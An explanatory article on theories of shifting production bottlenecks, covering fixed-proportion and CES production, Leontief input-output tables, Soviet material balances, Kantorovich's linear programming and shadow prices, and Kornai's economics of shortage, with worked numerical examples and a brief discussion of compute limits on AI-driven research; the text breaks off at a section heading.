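# Theories of shifting bottlenecks: why removing one limit on production exposes the next

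## What a bottleneck is and why the next one appears

A bottleneck is the part of a process that limits what the whole process can produce. *How do you identify limits in the production process*, a Columbia CaseWorks text for business students, defines it as the part where even a marginal change in capacity changes the capacity of the entire process. A bakery with plenty of flour and bakers but one small oven can sell only as much bread as the oven can bake, so a second oven raises sales. A tenth oven probably does not, because by then the bakery has run short of bakers or flour. Theories of shifting bottlenecks try to explain why relieving one limit exposes another, how long the next one lasts, and what a manager or a government should do about it.

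Theories of bottlenecks come from several disciplines. Economic planners in the twentieth century hoped to avoid bottlenecks by calculating them in advance. János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, traced chronic shortage to the institutions of socialist economies. The development economist Albert Hirschman thought a poor country could use its shortages as a guide to where to build next. Historians of technology describe inventors converging on whichever component lags behind the rest of a system, and factory engineers schedule whole plants around the slowest machine. Others treat bottlenecks as a lasting limit. William Baumol, for example, expected services with little productivity growth to absorb more and more of an economy's spending. In the 2020s, economists and AI researchers used the same reasoning to debate how much automation could speed up growth.

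### Fixed proportions

In the strictest case production follows a recipe. Two drivers with one tractor produce no more than one driver does, and a second tractor is just as useless to a lone driver; the example comes from *The Elasticity of Substitution*, a chapter of the textbook *Agricultural Production Economics*. Economists call this fixed-proportion production, or Leontief production after the economist Wassily Leontief. With three inputs the formula is

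Y = min(x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, x₃/a₃)

where Y is output, x₁ is the available amount of the first input, a₁ is the amount of it that one unit of output takes, and so on for the other two. Each ratio is the output that one input would allow if the others were unlimited. Actual output equals the smallest of the three.

Suppose a workshop makes tables. Each table takes 5 hours of carpentry, 2 hours on a planing machine and 3 boards. In a normal week the workshop has 200 hours of carpentry, 120 machine-hours and 270 boards.

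| | Carpentry allows | Planing allows | Boards allow | Tables made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 40 | 60 | 90 | 40 |
| Carpentry doubled | 80 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Planing also raised by half | 80 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

Carpentry is the bottleneck in a normal week. Economists also call a bottleneck the binding constraint, meaning the limit that currently holds output down. Relaxing it a little raises output. The planing machine stands idle for 40 hours and 150 boards stay on the rack. These unused hours and boards are slack, and adding more of a slack input does not raise output.

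When the owner doubles the carpentry, output rises only from 40 tables to 60, because the planing machine is now running all week. The carpenters have 100 hours to spare, so another hour of carpentry, which would have added a fifth of a table at the start, now adds nothing. (Planners call this marginal value the input's shadow price.) If the owner then buys more planing time, output rises to 80 and carpentry becomes the bottleneck again, even though the workshop has twice as much of it as at the start.

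A workshop may have no single bottleneck that it could relieve to raise output. With exactly 300 hours of carpentry and 120 of planing, both inputs run out at 60 tables. An extra hour of either alone doesn't increase output, but losing an hour of either reduces it. To make more tables, the workshop has to expand both inputs together.

### Inputs that partly replace one another

Few real processes are as rigid as the recipe. Carpenters can plane by hand, and careful cutting saves boards. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced independently in 1932 and 1933, according to HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution*. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines,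 and firms use about 5 percent more machinery per worker in response, σ is 0.5. Under fixed proportions, firms do not change the ratio, so σ is zero. For perfect substitutes, such as a farmer's own corn and equally good corn from a neighbour when both are used as cattle feed, σ is infinite.

Inputs with σ below one are complements (many papers say "gross complements"), and inputs with σ above one are substitutes. The economists Growiec and Muck call the side of one on which σ falls crucial for long-run growth. The reason is easiest to see in the constant-elasticity-of-substitution or CES function, a formula in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced it in a 1961 paper, whose making Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, reconstructs from archives. For two inputs L and K, usually labour and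 capital, one common form is

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here α, between zero and one, is the weight on L, and ρ carries the same information as σ:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equally σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Complements have a negative ρ. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0, where σ is one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches the workshop's minimum function, as the Minneapolis Fed's *The CES Production Functions* shows. The agricultural textbook and HET Website define ρ with the opposite sign, so complements have a positive ρ in those texts.

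Now let L grow without limit while K stays where it is. Start from L = K = 1, which makes Y equal to 1 as well. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by a growing number, and it shrinks towards zero. The whole first term disappears. What remains is ((1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ), and since K is 1, output can never exceed

(1−α)^(1/ρ)

times its starting level. With α = 0.5 the numbers are as follows.

| σ | ρ | Output with 10 times the L | Output with 1,000 times the L | Ceiling |
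|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2.33 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | none |

The ceiling becomes very sensitive to σ as σ approaches one, rising from 32 to 1,024 between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = −0.1. Yet after a tenfold increase in L, the two bottom rows differ little, at 2.8 and 3.2. Someone who has seen only modest changes in the mix of inputs could fit either one to the data and draw opposite conclusions about the far future. Davidson makes this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum post that applies the same ceilings to AI research, with L as the labour of AI researchers and K as computing power. He argues that economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while forecasts of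 automated research apply the formula to changes of many factors of ten.

Under a CES function with σ between zero and one, K becomes the bottleneck gradually. Unlike the spare carpenters in the workshop, who add nothing, extra L always raises output, but by less and less. At σ = 0.5, a one percent increase in L raises output by 0.5 percent at the start, but by only about 0.09 percent once L has grown tenfold.

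The ceiling also depends on the starting point. A commenter under Davidson's post imagines an AI laboratory with today's computers and a single slow-thinking researcher, Bob. If Bob's situation is set as L = K = 1, the same arithmetic caps progress at a few times his pace, however many brilliant colleagues he gains. That is absurd, since real laboratories already go much faster. The objection is a good one. For any starting point, the ceiling is s^(1/ρ), where s is the percentage by which output rises when K alone rises by one percent. Setting L = K and α = 0.5 assumes that s is one half. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1.1 if K is already scarce and s is 0.9, but 10 if K is plentiful and s is 0.1. Bob has plentiful computers, so his ceiling is higher than the one-half assumption implies. A forecast therefore needs evidence for its starting point as well as for σ.

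The same logic applies to any number of inputs. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a long list of tasks with σ below one. In a simple case without weights, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task. If the other tasks had finite output, the total would be even lower. Jones and Tonetti call an essential task a weak link when its low output limits the total however much the other tasks improve.

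### Three ways a bottleneck moves

In the workshop, the bottleneck moved because the owner paid to move it. Managers and governments usually have this kind of deliberate relief in mind, and it raises the question of when to stop. Employ America's *Potential Output and Port Capacity* criticises economists who sum up an economy's capacity in one aggregate figure, because they give up at the first constraint when working through the early ones may be better for development. It adds that sectors adjust at different speeds. Construction and trucking may lack workers, while car makers may be waiting for goods from a congested supply route, so after an official clears one obstacle, the next may take a very different amount of time to clear.

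A bottleneck can also move when nothing in the plant changes. Take two machines in a row, with no room to store parts between them. Each makes 8 parts in a bad hour and 12 in a good one. Good and bad hours are equally likely, so each machine averages 10. The line makes 12 only when both machines have a good hour, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it makes 8, so its average is 9. The first machine alone holds the line back in a quarter of all hours, and the second alone does in another quarter. An engineer who visits once and replaces the slower machine has therefore learned little about the line. Lasting differences between machines also produce bottlenecks by themselves. Lawrence and Buss (1995), in *Economic analysis of production bottlenecks*, use a model of queues to show that bottlenecks are inevitable wherever jobs arrive at different rates, machines process them at different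 rates, or resources differ in cost.

When capacities grow at different rates, the bottleneck can take years to shift. For example, a product might need software and on-site installation in fixed proportions. Suppose software capacity is enough for 50 units and grows by 5 percent a year, while installation capacity is enough for 100 and grows by 1 percent. Output grows at 5 percent for almost eighteen years. Then installation becomes the bottleneck, and output growth drops to 1 percent and stays there, even though software capacity still grows at 5 percent. If one input could partly substitute for the other, growth would decline gradually.

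Jones and Tonetti see this kind of drift across the American economy. By their accounting, the productivity of machines at the tasks they perform has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. They also point to the share of income that goes to the owners of computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while computing power multiplied. A σ below one implies such a fall, because when one input becomes abundant and cheap, total spending on it falls relative to spending on the rest. This simple explanation does not fit the earlier rise, though in task models of this kind the rise could reflect firms giving new tasks to computers. A single series of income shares can provide little more than suggestive evidence.

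Bottlenecks can also shift between industries. In *Bottlenecks, Sectoral Imbalances, and the US Productivity Slowdown*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson observe that an industry's innovations depend on complementary innovations among its suppliers. Rapid progress in electronics may then do little for a manufacturer whose other suppliers do not innovate. They report evidence from data on patents, productivity and trade between industries that is consistent with the idea that such imbalance helps explain disappointing American productivity growth since the 1970s.

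### Where the theories disagree

Almost everyone in these debates accepts the arithmetic above. They disagree on four points about which numbers and which time scale describe the world.

The most basic of them is how easily other inputs can replace a scarce one, and the answer may change with time. When fuel prices soared in the 1970s and early 1980s, American farmers barely altered their mix of inputs. *The Elasticity of Substitution* gives two possible reasons, which are that almost nothing replaces fuel on a farm or that farmers need more than a few years to replace it. The bottleneck is permanent if the first reason is right, but if the second is right, it lasts only until farmers replace their machinery, which takes about the lifetime of a tractor.

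People also disagree about how fast effort shifts to the next bottleneck. Scarce links earn high returns, as Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, so investors and inventors have a reason to work on them. If Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson are right, the imbalance lasted for decades despite that incentive. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work around a shortage in days or weeks.

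Some tasks may always need people. Jones observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because someone must still decide which calculation to run. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth becomes explosive only once the last weak links are automated. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI executives' large ones mostly to how seriously each group takes such links.

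The last dispute is whether computing power would hold back AI research after AI systems had taken over the researchers' work. New ideas need experiments, which require chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing power for experiments, computing power for training and human labour as separate possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements but leaves the limit on experiments to later work. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ between computing power and research labour at four AI companies. One specification gave 2.58, which implies no ceiling, and another gave roughly zero, which implies fixed proportions. Davidson guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which under the assumptions of the table above would let research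 speed up at least thirtyfold before computing power prevented further acceleration.

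## Calculating bottlenecks: input-output tables and linear programming

In the table-making workshop, anyone with the recipe and a list of stocks could work out the bottleneck, and the next one, by hand. Some twentieth-century economists and mathematicians thought that a factory, or even a country, differed from the workshop mainly in size. They saw a bottleneck as a technical fact that followed from the recipes, the capacities and the goods the planner wanted, so a planner with good figures could find it in advance.

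### Leontief's table

Bottlenecks are harder to calculate for a country than for a workshop because a country's industries use one another's products. Steelworks need electricity and power stations need steel, so the output required of each depends on the other. Wassily Leontief handled this circularity with an input-output table, which records how much of each industry's product every industry uses. He calculated one for the American economy in 1941. According to Econlib's *Wassily Leontief*, this work and its later refinements earned him the Nobel Prize in 1973.

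Each coefficient in the table is the amount of one product that a unit of another takes. Together the coefficients form a matrix, A. Let x be the list of total outputs and d the final demand, meaning what households, government, investors and foreign buyers take. Output has to cover both the industries' own use and final demand:

x = Ax + d, and therefore x = (I − A)^(−1) d

Here I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − A)^(−1), the Leontief inverse, includes both direct and indirect needs: the electricity used to make steel, the electricity used to make the steel that power stations use, and so on without end.

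Take an economy with two industries.

| | Used per unit of steel | Used per unit of electricity | Final demand | Required output | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 30 | 75 | 90 |
| Electricity | 0.4 | 0.1 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Of the 75 units of steel, steelworks use 15, power stations use 30, and 30 are left for final users. Electricity is the bottleneck because it runs at full capacity, while steel has 15 units of slack. Suppose the planner raises electricity capacity by 30 percent, to 130, and wants more of both goods in the same proportions. Final demand can grow by only 20 percent, to 36 and 72, because steel output then reaches its limit of 90. This leaves 10 units of the new electricity capacity idle. The planner can predict this by dividing each capacity by current output, which gives 90/75 = 1.2 for steel and 130/100 = 1.3 for electricity. The smaller ratio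 sets the limit, as in the workshop.

The answer depends on the mix of goods people want. If they would accept 33 units of steel and 81 of electricity, both industries could run at full capacity.

Leontief's formula gives a usable answer only if the industries produce more than they use up. David Hawkins, a philosopher, and the economist Herbert Simon stated the exact requirement in 1949. With two industries it is

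1 − a₁₁ > 0 and (1 − a₁₁)(1 − a₂₂) − a₁₂a₂₁ > 0

where a₁₂ is the amount of product 1 in a unit of product 2. With more industries, the determinant of every top-left block of I − A must be positive. *David Hawkins and the making of the Hawkins-Simon conditions* (2021) describes these conditions as necessary and sufficient for an input-output system to be viable, and Giorgi (2023), in *Proofs of the Hawkins-Simon Conditions and Other Related Topics*, surveys several ways of proving them.

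In the example the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.6, so the economy passes. Making a unit of steel takes 0.2 units of steel directly. It also takes 0.4 units of electricity, each of which needs a third of a unit of steel once the power stations' own consumption is included, so making a unit of steel uses a third of a unit of steel in total. If steelmaking took 2.4 units of electricity instead of 0.4, making a unit of steel would use a whole unit of steel, and none would be left for other uses. Larger steelworks and power stations would only consume more of each other's output, so this would not be a bottleneck in the ordinary sense.

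### Why Soviet planners stopped early

Soviet planners dealt with the same circularity by drawing up a balance sheet for each important commodity, rather than by inverting a matrix. Each sheet listed planned sources on one side and planned uses on the other, and planners tried to make all the sheets balance at once. Correcting one sheet upset others. Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017) gives an example from Alec Nove, an economist who studied the Soviet system. A decision to produce more oil in Siberia requires more machinery and equipment, whose makers then need more inputs, and planners could not trace every effect.

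Manove and Weitzman (1978), in *Aggregation for Material Balances*, model the procedure as a series of corrections:

x(t) = A·x(t−1) + d

In each round, an industry's managers work out what inputs their target requires and order them. Each supplier adds the orders it receives to the final demand for its product, and the total becomes its target for the next round. Nobody needs to know the whole of A. Each round multiplies the remaining error by A, so in any viable economy the error shrinks towards zero. Manove and Weitzman stress that this is only a model of what planners did.

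Suppose planners in the two-industry economy want the 20 percent increase in final demand and start from the old outputs. The correct targets are 90 and 120.

| Round | Steel target | Electricity target | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100 | 15 and 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 112 | 9 and 8 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 115.6 | 4.2 and 4.4 |
| 3 | 87.8 | 117.9 | 2.2 and 2.1 |

Round 1 adds only the extra final demand. Round 2 adds the inputs needed to make it, and round 3 adds the inputs needed to make those inputs. If the planners stop after round 2, final users get about 34 units of steel instead of 36, and 69.7 units of electricity instead of 72. In the blog post *Optimizing things in the USSR*, Said (2016) blames critical shortages and idle factories on this habit of adjusting the direct suppliers but not their suppliers.

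Planners had practical reasons to stop, since they calculated by hand and had deadlines to meet. Markevich and Gregory describe Soviet supply planning as complicated and often late, with relatively few goods under central control. "Merchants and Mechanics" puts the number of goods at 12 million and the number of balances at fewer than 30,000.

The number of goods looks like a worse obstacle than the number of rounds. Manove and Weitzman ran the procedure twenty times on a Soviet table for 1966 with 19 sectors, starting from targets with random errors. On average, 22 percent of the initial imbalance remained after one round, 3.5 percent after two and 0.88 percent after three. Results in practice would have been worse, because the test assumed that the initial targets were already consistent in total and that firms within a sector could settle their dealings with each other almost at once.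 A more serious problem is that a table with 19 sectors groups together most of the goods that can run short, so a planner can balance the total tons of steel while a builder still waits for a particular grade.

Some imbalances also take longer to correct than others, because goods that pass through several industries tend to set off longer chains of corrections. By Manove and Weitzman's measure, a rouble of imbalance in metals affects the speed of balancing more than four times as much as a rouble in agriculture. When they used such weights instead of ordinary prices to make the initial targets consistent, the imbalance left after three rounds was 0.35 percent rather than 0.88 percent. But they point out that a planning office with enough information to calculate the best weights could calculate the correct targets directly.

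Planners who did not finish the calculation had to deal with the shortages afterwards. According to Linz's *Material Balances*, they generally left the prices of scarce goods alone and cut supplies to low-priority sectors, mostly those closest to the consumer. Sometimes the targets themselves were out of reach. In *The Overambitious First Soviet Five-Year Plan*, Hunter applied later plan-testing methods to the 1929–33 plan and found it unachievable.

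### Kantorovich's machines

Leontief's table has one recipe per product, so the planner can choose only the final demand. In 1938 Leonid Kantorovich, a mathematician in Leningrad, met a problem in which the difficulty was choosing the method. The laboratory of the Plywood Trust had eight peeling machines and five types of wood, and some machines were relatively better at one type than at another. The trust wanted the largest possible output in fixed proportions.

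Kantorovich's 1939 paper, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (English translation, Kantorovich 1960), begins with a smaller example. A factory makes an article from two parts, and each group of machines can spend the day on either part or divide its time between them.

| | First parts in a day | Or second parts in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Three milling machines | 30 | 60 |
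| Three turret lathes | 60 | 90 |
| One automatic lathe | 30 | 80 |

If every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, the factory finishes 77 articles a day. In the time it takes to make one first part, a milling machine could make 2 second parts, a turret lathe 1.5 and the automatic lathe 2.67. The turret lathes should therefore make only first parts and the automatic lathe only second parts, while the milling machines divide their time so that the totals of the two parts are equal. This raises output to 86 articles a day, 11 percent more, without any new equipment.

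Common sense is not enough when there are more machines and parts. Kantorovich estimated that solving the plywood problem by the ordinary rules of analysis would take about a billion trials. He instead looked for one number per part, which he called a resolving multiplier. The calculator gives the parts trial values and assigns each machine to the part on which its output is worth most. If this yields too few of some part, the calculator raises that part's value until another machine switches to it, then repeats the process. In the small example, the right values are 2 for the first part and 1 for the second. The turret lathes' output is then worth 120 on first parts and 90 on second parts, and the automatic lathe's is worth 60 and 80. The milling machines' output is worth 60 on either part, so they can split their day between the two.

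For the Plywood Trust, the method raised output from 946.0 to 991.8 units, or 4.8 percent, compared with giving every machine the same mix. Kantorovich thought the gain was modest because the machines, though they differed in speed, had almost the same relative strengths. He replied to people who thought 4 or 5 percent hardly worth the trouble that the calculation cost almost nothing and that even a tenth of a percent was a tremendous sum across a national economy.

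Kantorovich was concerned with shortages as well as efficiency. A Communist Party congress had heard that builders had missed their targets despite having the money, mainly because they lacked certain materials and skilled workers. Design offices often chose arbitrarily between brick and reinforced concrete, one building at a time. Kantorovich proposed that planners list two or three acceptable designs for each building, then choose among them for a whole region at once, even with 100 or 200 structures. Which materials run short depends partly on the designs chosen, so choosing them together can prevent some bottlenecks without producing more material.

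### Dantzig, Koopmans and the price of a limit

Kantorovich's problems belong to what is now called linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under linear limits. According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, he discovered it some years before George Dantzig's work in the United States. Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner of the set of possible plans and moves along an edge to a better corner. It repeats this until no neighbouring corner is better. Because the function and the limits are linear, no other corner can then be better either.

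The economist Tjalling Koopmans did much to connect this mathematics with the theory of prices. His *A Note About Kantorovich's Paper* (1960) introduced the translation to Western readers and classed all the problems in it as linear programming. At first sight he did not think Kantorovich's procedure was equivalent to Dantzig's. Van de Panne and Rahnama later showed in *The First Algorithm for Linear Programming* that it is equivalent, with a special rule for choosing the next move. Kantorovich and Koopmans shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics, as Econlib's entry on Kantorovich records.

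A small linear programme shows what the prices mean. A plant makes x pumps, which earn 3 each, and y valves, which earn 2 each. A pump takes two hours in the furnace and a valve takes one. Each takes an hour of assembly, and each pump also needs a motor. The plant has F furnace hours, 80 assembly hours and 40 motors.

Maximise 3x + 2y subject to 2x + y ≤ F, x + y ≤ 80 and x ≤ 40, with neither x nor y negative.

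While furnace time is very scarce, the plant should make only valves, which earn 2 per furnace hour against 1.5 for pumps. At F = 80, assembly time runs out too. From then on, each extra furnace hour lets the plant make one pump in place of a valve, for a gain of 1. At F = 120 the motors run out, and further furnace hours add nothing.

| Furnace hours F | Pumps | Valves | Largest earnings | Price of a furnace hour | Price of an assembly hour | Price of a motor |
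|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 | 0 | F | 2F | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 to 120 | F − 80 | 160 − F | F + 80 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above 120 | 40 | 40 | 200 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The last three columns are shadow prices, measured here in earnings. They need not be related to what the resources cost in a market. The shadow price of a furnace hour changes at F = 80 and F = 120, so at those points a plant would lose more earnings by giving up an hour than it would gain by adding one.

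Every linear programme has a twin, called its dual, in which the prices are the unknowns. For the plant, the dual looks for prices u, v and w of furnace hours, assembly hours and motors that make the total value of the resources

Fu + 80v + 40w

as small as possible. The inputs to a pump must be worth at least the 3 that it earns, so 2u + v + w ≥ 3, and the inputs to a valve at least 2, so u + v ≥ 2. No plan can earn more than the value of the resources at such prices. With F = 100 and prices of 1, 1 and 0, they are worth 180. Making 20 pumps and 60 valves earns exactly 180. It is therefore the best plan, and nobody needs to examine the others. Kantorovich saw the practical use of such a check: an engineer could leave the long calculation to an assistant and verify the result in 10 or 15 minutes.

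At the optimum, a resource with slack, like the workshop's spare carpentry, has a price of zero, and the plant makes no product whose inputs are worth more than the product earns. When the plant has fewer than 80 furnace hours, a pump would use furnace time worth 4 and earn only 3, so the plant makes no pumps. Economists call this pair of rules complementary slackness.

Kantorovich in effect stated the rule about slack resources in a footnote, and one of his examples illustrates it. Three excavators have to move three kinds of soil at equal rates. By van de Panne and Rahnama's recalculation, they can move 70.5 cubic metres of each kind an hour (Kantorovich has 70.8). This takes about 45.4 units of another resource, which could be electric power. If only 43 units are available, the rate falls to 69.6. His multipliers then imply that one more unit of power would raise the rate by about 0.37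 cubic metres an hour. The gain per unit stays the same until the supply reaches 45.4 units, then drops to zero.

### Why the price misleads about large expansions

A shadow price applies to additional units only as long as the same limits stay binding. Suppose the pump plant has 60 furnace hours and its manager considers adding 80 more. The extra hours would raise earnings from 120 to 200, a gain of 80, which is half the 160 implied by the current shadow price of 2. The first 20 hours would add 40, the next 40 hours another 40, and the last 20 hours nothing. Assembly time, which has a shadow price of zero before the expansion, would then have the highest in the plant.

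Lacaze (1978), in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures*, describes the general pattern, in which the best attainable result is a piecewise linear function of the resource limits and each set of prices holds only within its own "validity set". In a maximisation problem like this one, the price of a resource never rises as its own supply grows. Valuing a large expansion at the current price can therefore overstate its benefit but not understate it.

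Kantorovich's factory has the same property. His multipliers imply that a second automatic lathe would add 26.7 articles a day, but solving the problem again with two automatic lathes gives a gain of 22.4, because the second lathe changes the relative value of the two parts from 2 to 2.67. Kantorovich noted that the ratio would shift, and he recommended the multipliers only for small changes in the programme.

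This defect is minor for a single plant, because the manager can use the prices to decide which expansions to consider and then solve the programme again for each. (Eliyahu Goldratt's theory of constraints, a later method of factory management, avoids the full programme by dealing with one bottleneck at a time.) Recalculating everything is much harder for a national economy, and planners were tempted to rely on the prices instead.

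### Planning on two levels

In *Two-Level Planning* (1965), János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták proposed a way to divide a single linear programme for the whole economy between a central office and the sectors. The central office distributes scarce resources among the sectors, and each sector solves its own smaller programme. The office looks for the distribution that maximises the sum of the sectors' results, but it does not need to know how each sector works.

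The centre does need some information from the sectors, and shadow prices are an obvious candidate. If steel is worth more in shipbuilding than in construction, the centre can move some steel to shipbuilding, but the prices don't show how much to move. Suppose the pump plant shares 140 furnace hours with a foundry that always earns 1.5 per hour. With 70 hours each, they earn 245 together. The plant reports a price of 2 and the foundry 1.5, so the centre gives the plant all the hours. Total earnings fall to 200 and the plant's price drops to zero. The centre then gives all the hours to the foundry, and earnings come to 210. The best division, 80 hours for the plant and 60 for the foundry, earns 250, but the centre never reaches it if it always gives all the hours to whichever reports the higher price.

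Kornai and Lipták treat the exchange as a game between the centre, which chooses allocations, and the sectors, which choose prices. Each side responds to the average of all the other's earlier moves, so the averages gradually settle. This can take a long time, and Kornai (1969), in *Man-Machine Planning*, reported that all methods that break up a large programme like this had turned out to converge slowly. Lacaze thought the main difficulty with the Kornai–Lipták procedure was that it used prices outside their validity sets, and he designed his own procedures to avoid this. In the furnace example, the centre could have found the best division at once if a plant had reported "2 an hour, but only up to 80 hours".

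Hungarian planners tried some of this mathematics. In the introduction to an earlier version of their paper, Kornai and Lipták (1963) describe calculations, some already finished, that chose the best combination of production, exports, imports and investment for each of several industrial sectors. These calculations covered only parts of the economy, so they are little evidence that anyone could have run a whole country this way.

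### Changing recipes and padded figures

All these methods can mislead when recipes change. Suppose that steelmaking in the two-industry economy comes to need 0.6 units of electricity per unit of steel instead of 0.4. Electricity would then still be the bottleneck after its 30 percent expansion, and final demand could rise only 6 percent above its original level instead of 20. A planner who still used the old coefficient would overestimate the gain and expand the wrong industry next.

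Linear programming allows several recipes for the same product. Kantorovich's building designs were alternative recipes for the same school or bridge, and a planner can add a new one whenever engineers develop it. But a planner cannot include in advance the methods that firms discover only once an input becomes scarce. Economists have tried to measure how often firms make such discoveries by estimating elasticities of substitution.

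Unreliable data are a more damaging problem. Kantorovich had met several versions of this objection by 1939. When told that enterprises often lacked the necessary figures, he replied that they needed the same figures for wages, norms and any plan, good or bad. If a relevant detail was missing, the planner could find the optimum first and then adjust it, since the method also showed which other plans came close. If the figures were only approximate, he expected the errors to matter less over many decisions. Someone who picks the larger of two eggs may get a rotten one, but is very unlikely to choose badly overall when picking the 500 largest from a box of 1,000.

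The argument about the eggs is sound if the errors are accidental, but Soviet managers had reasons to err in one direction. Linz writes that they knew their output targets would be high, so they ordered more inputs than they needed and reported less capacity than they had. Averaging over a thousand factories does not remove a distortion they all share. If the steelworks in the example reported a capacity of 81 instead of 90, the planner would conclude that expanding electricity could raise final demand by only 8 percent, and might build steelworks that nobody needed.

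Kantorovich also considered the objection that official procedures would obstruct his method. For example, once the authorities had allotted materials to enterprises for the quarter, nobody could move them, even if a better plan required it. He did not think this was a fundamental obstacle, and had no doubt that the procedures would change if people generally recognised that the best plan brought a significant gain to the economy. His method could calculate that gain, but it gave neither the officials nor the managers who padded their orders any personal reason to want it.

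## Kornai: shortage as a product of the economic system

János Kornai's early work on planning, like most planning theory of its time, was very remote from how planners worked, according to Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021). His later work started from the behaviour of firms. In *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (1979) and the book *Economics of Shortage* (1980), he traced shortages of consumer goods, housing, materials, investment goods and labour to common causes in the institutions of socialist economies. If he was right, better planning tables could not have ended the shortages, because managers and ministries would have kept creating new shortages.

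### Three limits on a firm

A firm that tries to produce more can run into three limits. It may lack physical resources (materials, machines or workers), it may lack buyers, or it may lack money. Its output is the smallest of the amounts that the three allow. Kornai classified economic systems by the limit that normally stops their firms. Take two bicycle factories:

| | Inputs allow | Buyers want | Budget covers | Output |
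|---|---|---|---|---|
| State factory | 800 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 800 |
| Private factory | 1,200 | 900 | 1,000 | 900 |

The state factory is resource-constrained. It would make more bicycles if it had more tubing or more welders, and 300 buyers go without. The private factory is demand-constrained, since it has the inputs and the money to make another 100 bicycles but nobody wants them at the current price. Kornai calls an economy a shortage economy when most of its firms are resource-constrained, and a surplus economy when most are demand-constrained. A surplus economy has full shelves, but it also has idle factories and chronic unemployment. Kornai still preferred it, though Nuti (2014) notes that he recognised unemployment as an evil.

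Real economies mix the two types. In *What Economics of Shortage and The Socialist System Have to Say* (2012), Kornai points out that a black market survived even the harshest years of Stalinism, and that capitalist countries contain "islands" of shortage, such as state hospitals with long waiting lists.

### What a firm does when one input is missing

Suppose a factory plans to make 100 washing machines in a month. Each takes 10 kilograms of thin steel sheet, but only 600 of the 1,000 kilograms arrive.

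If the manager waits for the rest, the factory makes 60 machines. The motors for the other 40 stay in the storeroom and the assembly workers have little to do for part of the month, so the shortage of one input creates slack in the others.

The manager may instead use thicker sheet, at 15 kilograms per machine. Kornai calls this forced substitution, because the buyer takes the replacement only when what they wanted is unavailable. The factory meets its target, but it uses 600 kilograms of thick sheet that a boiler factory needed to make 20 boilers, at 30 kilograms each. It also uses 1,200 kilograms of steel on washing machines instead of 1,000, so steel as a whole becomes scarcer.

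A third option is to change the product. If a smaller washing machine takes only 6 kilograms of thin sheet, the factory can make 100 and report the plan fulfilled. Large families must then buy a machine that is too small or keep waiting, so the forced substitution passes from the factory to its customers. Kornai saw the same thing in Hungarian health care, where patients received cheaper medicines than usual and could not choose their doctor or hospital.

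Whichever option they choose, managers learn to order more next time. Imagine ten factories that each need 100 tonnes of steel, and a supplier with 800 tonnes that delivers the same percentage of every order. At first each factory orders 100 tonnes and gets 80. Each then orders 125, expecting to receive 80 percent, but total orders have risen to 1,250 tonnes, so the supplier can deliver only 64 percent and each factory gets 80 tonnes again. If they all adjust again, they order about 156 tonnes each and get 51 percent. The real gap between need and supply is still 200 tonnes, but a planner who adds up the orders sees a gap of more than 760.

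Deliveries are rarely this even in practice. One factory may receive its whole inflated order and hoard most of it, while another stops work because it is a few tonnes short. Shortage and slack can therefore coexist, and each helps to cause the other. Labour followed the same pattern. Kornai recalls that many Hungarian workplaces were short of workers while many others had "unemployment within the gates", meaning people on the payroll with little to do.

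Hoarding should also show up in the composition of stocks. A firm that cannot rely on its suppliers keeps large stocks of inputs, but it has few finished goods because customers take them at once. A firm that struggles to find customers holds more unsold finished goods and needs few inputs in stock, since its suppliers are eager to deliver. The ratio of input stocks to output stocks is thus a rough measure of shortage. Socialist firms did tend to hold their stocks as inputs, while firms in market economies held more of theirs as finished goods. This supports Kornai's description of the two systems more than his explanation, because managers would hoard inputs under any lasting shortage, whatever its cause.

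### Soft budgets and investment hunger

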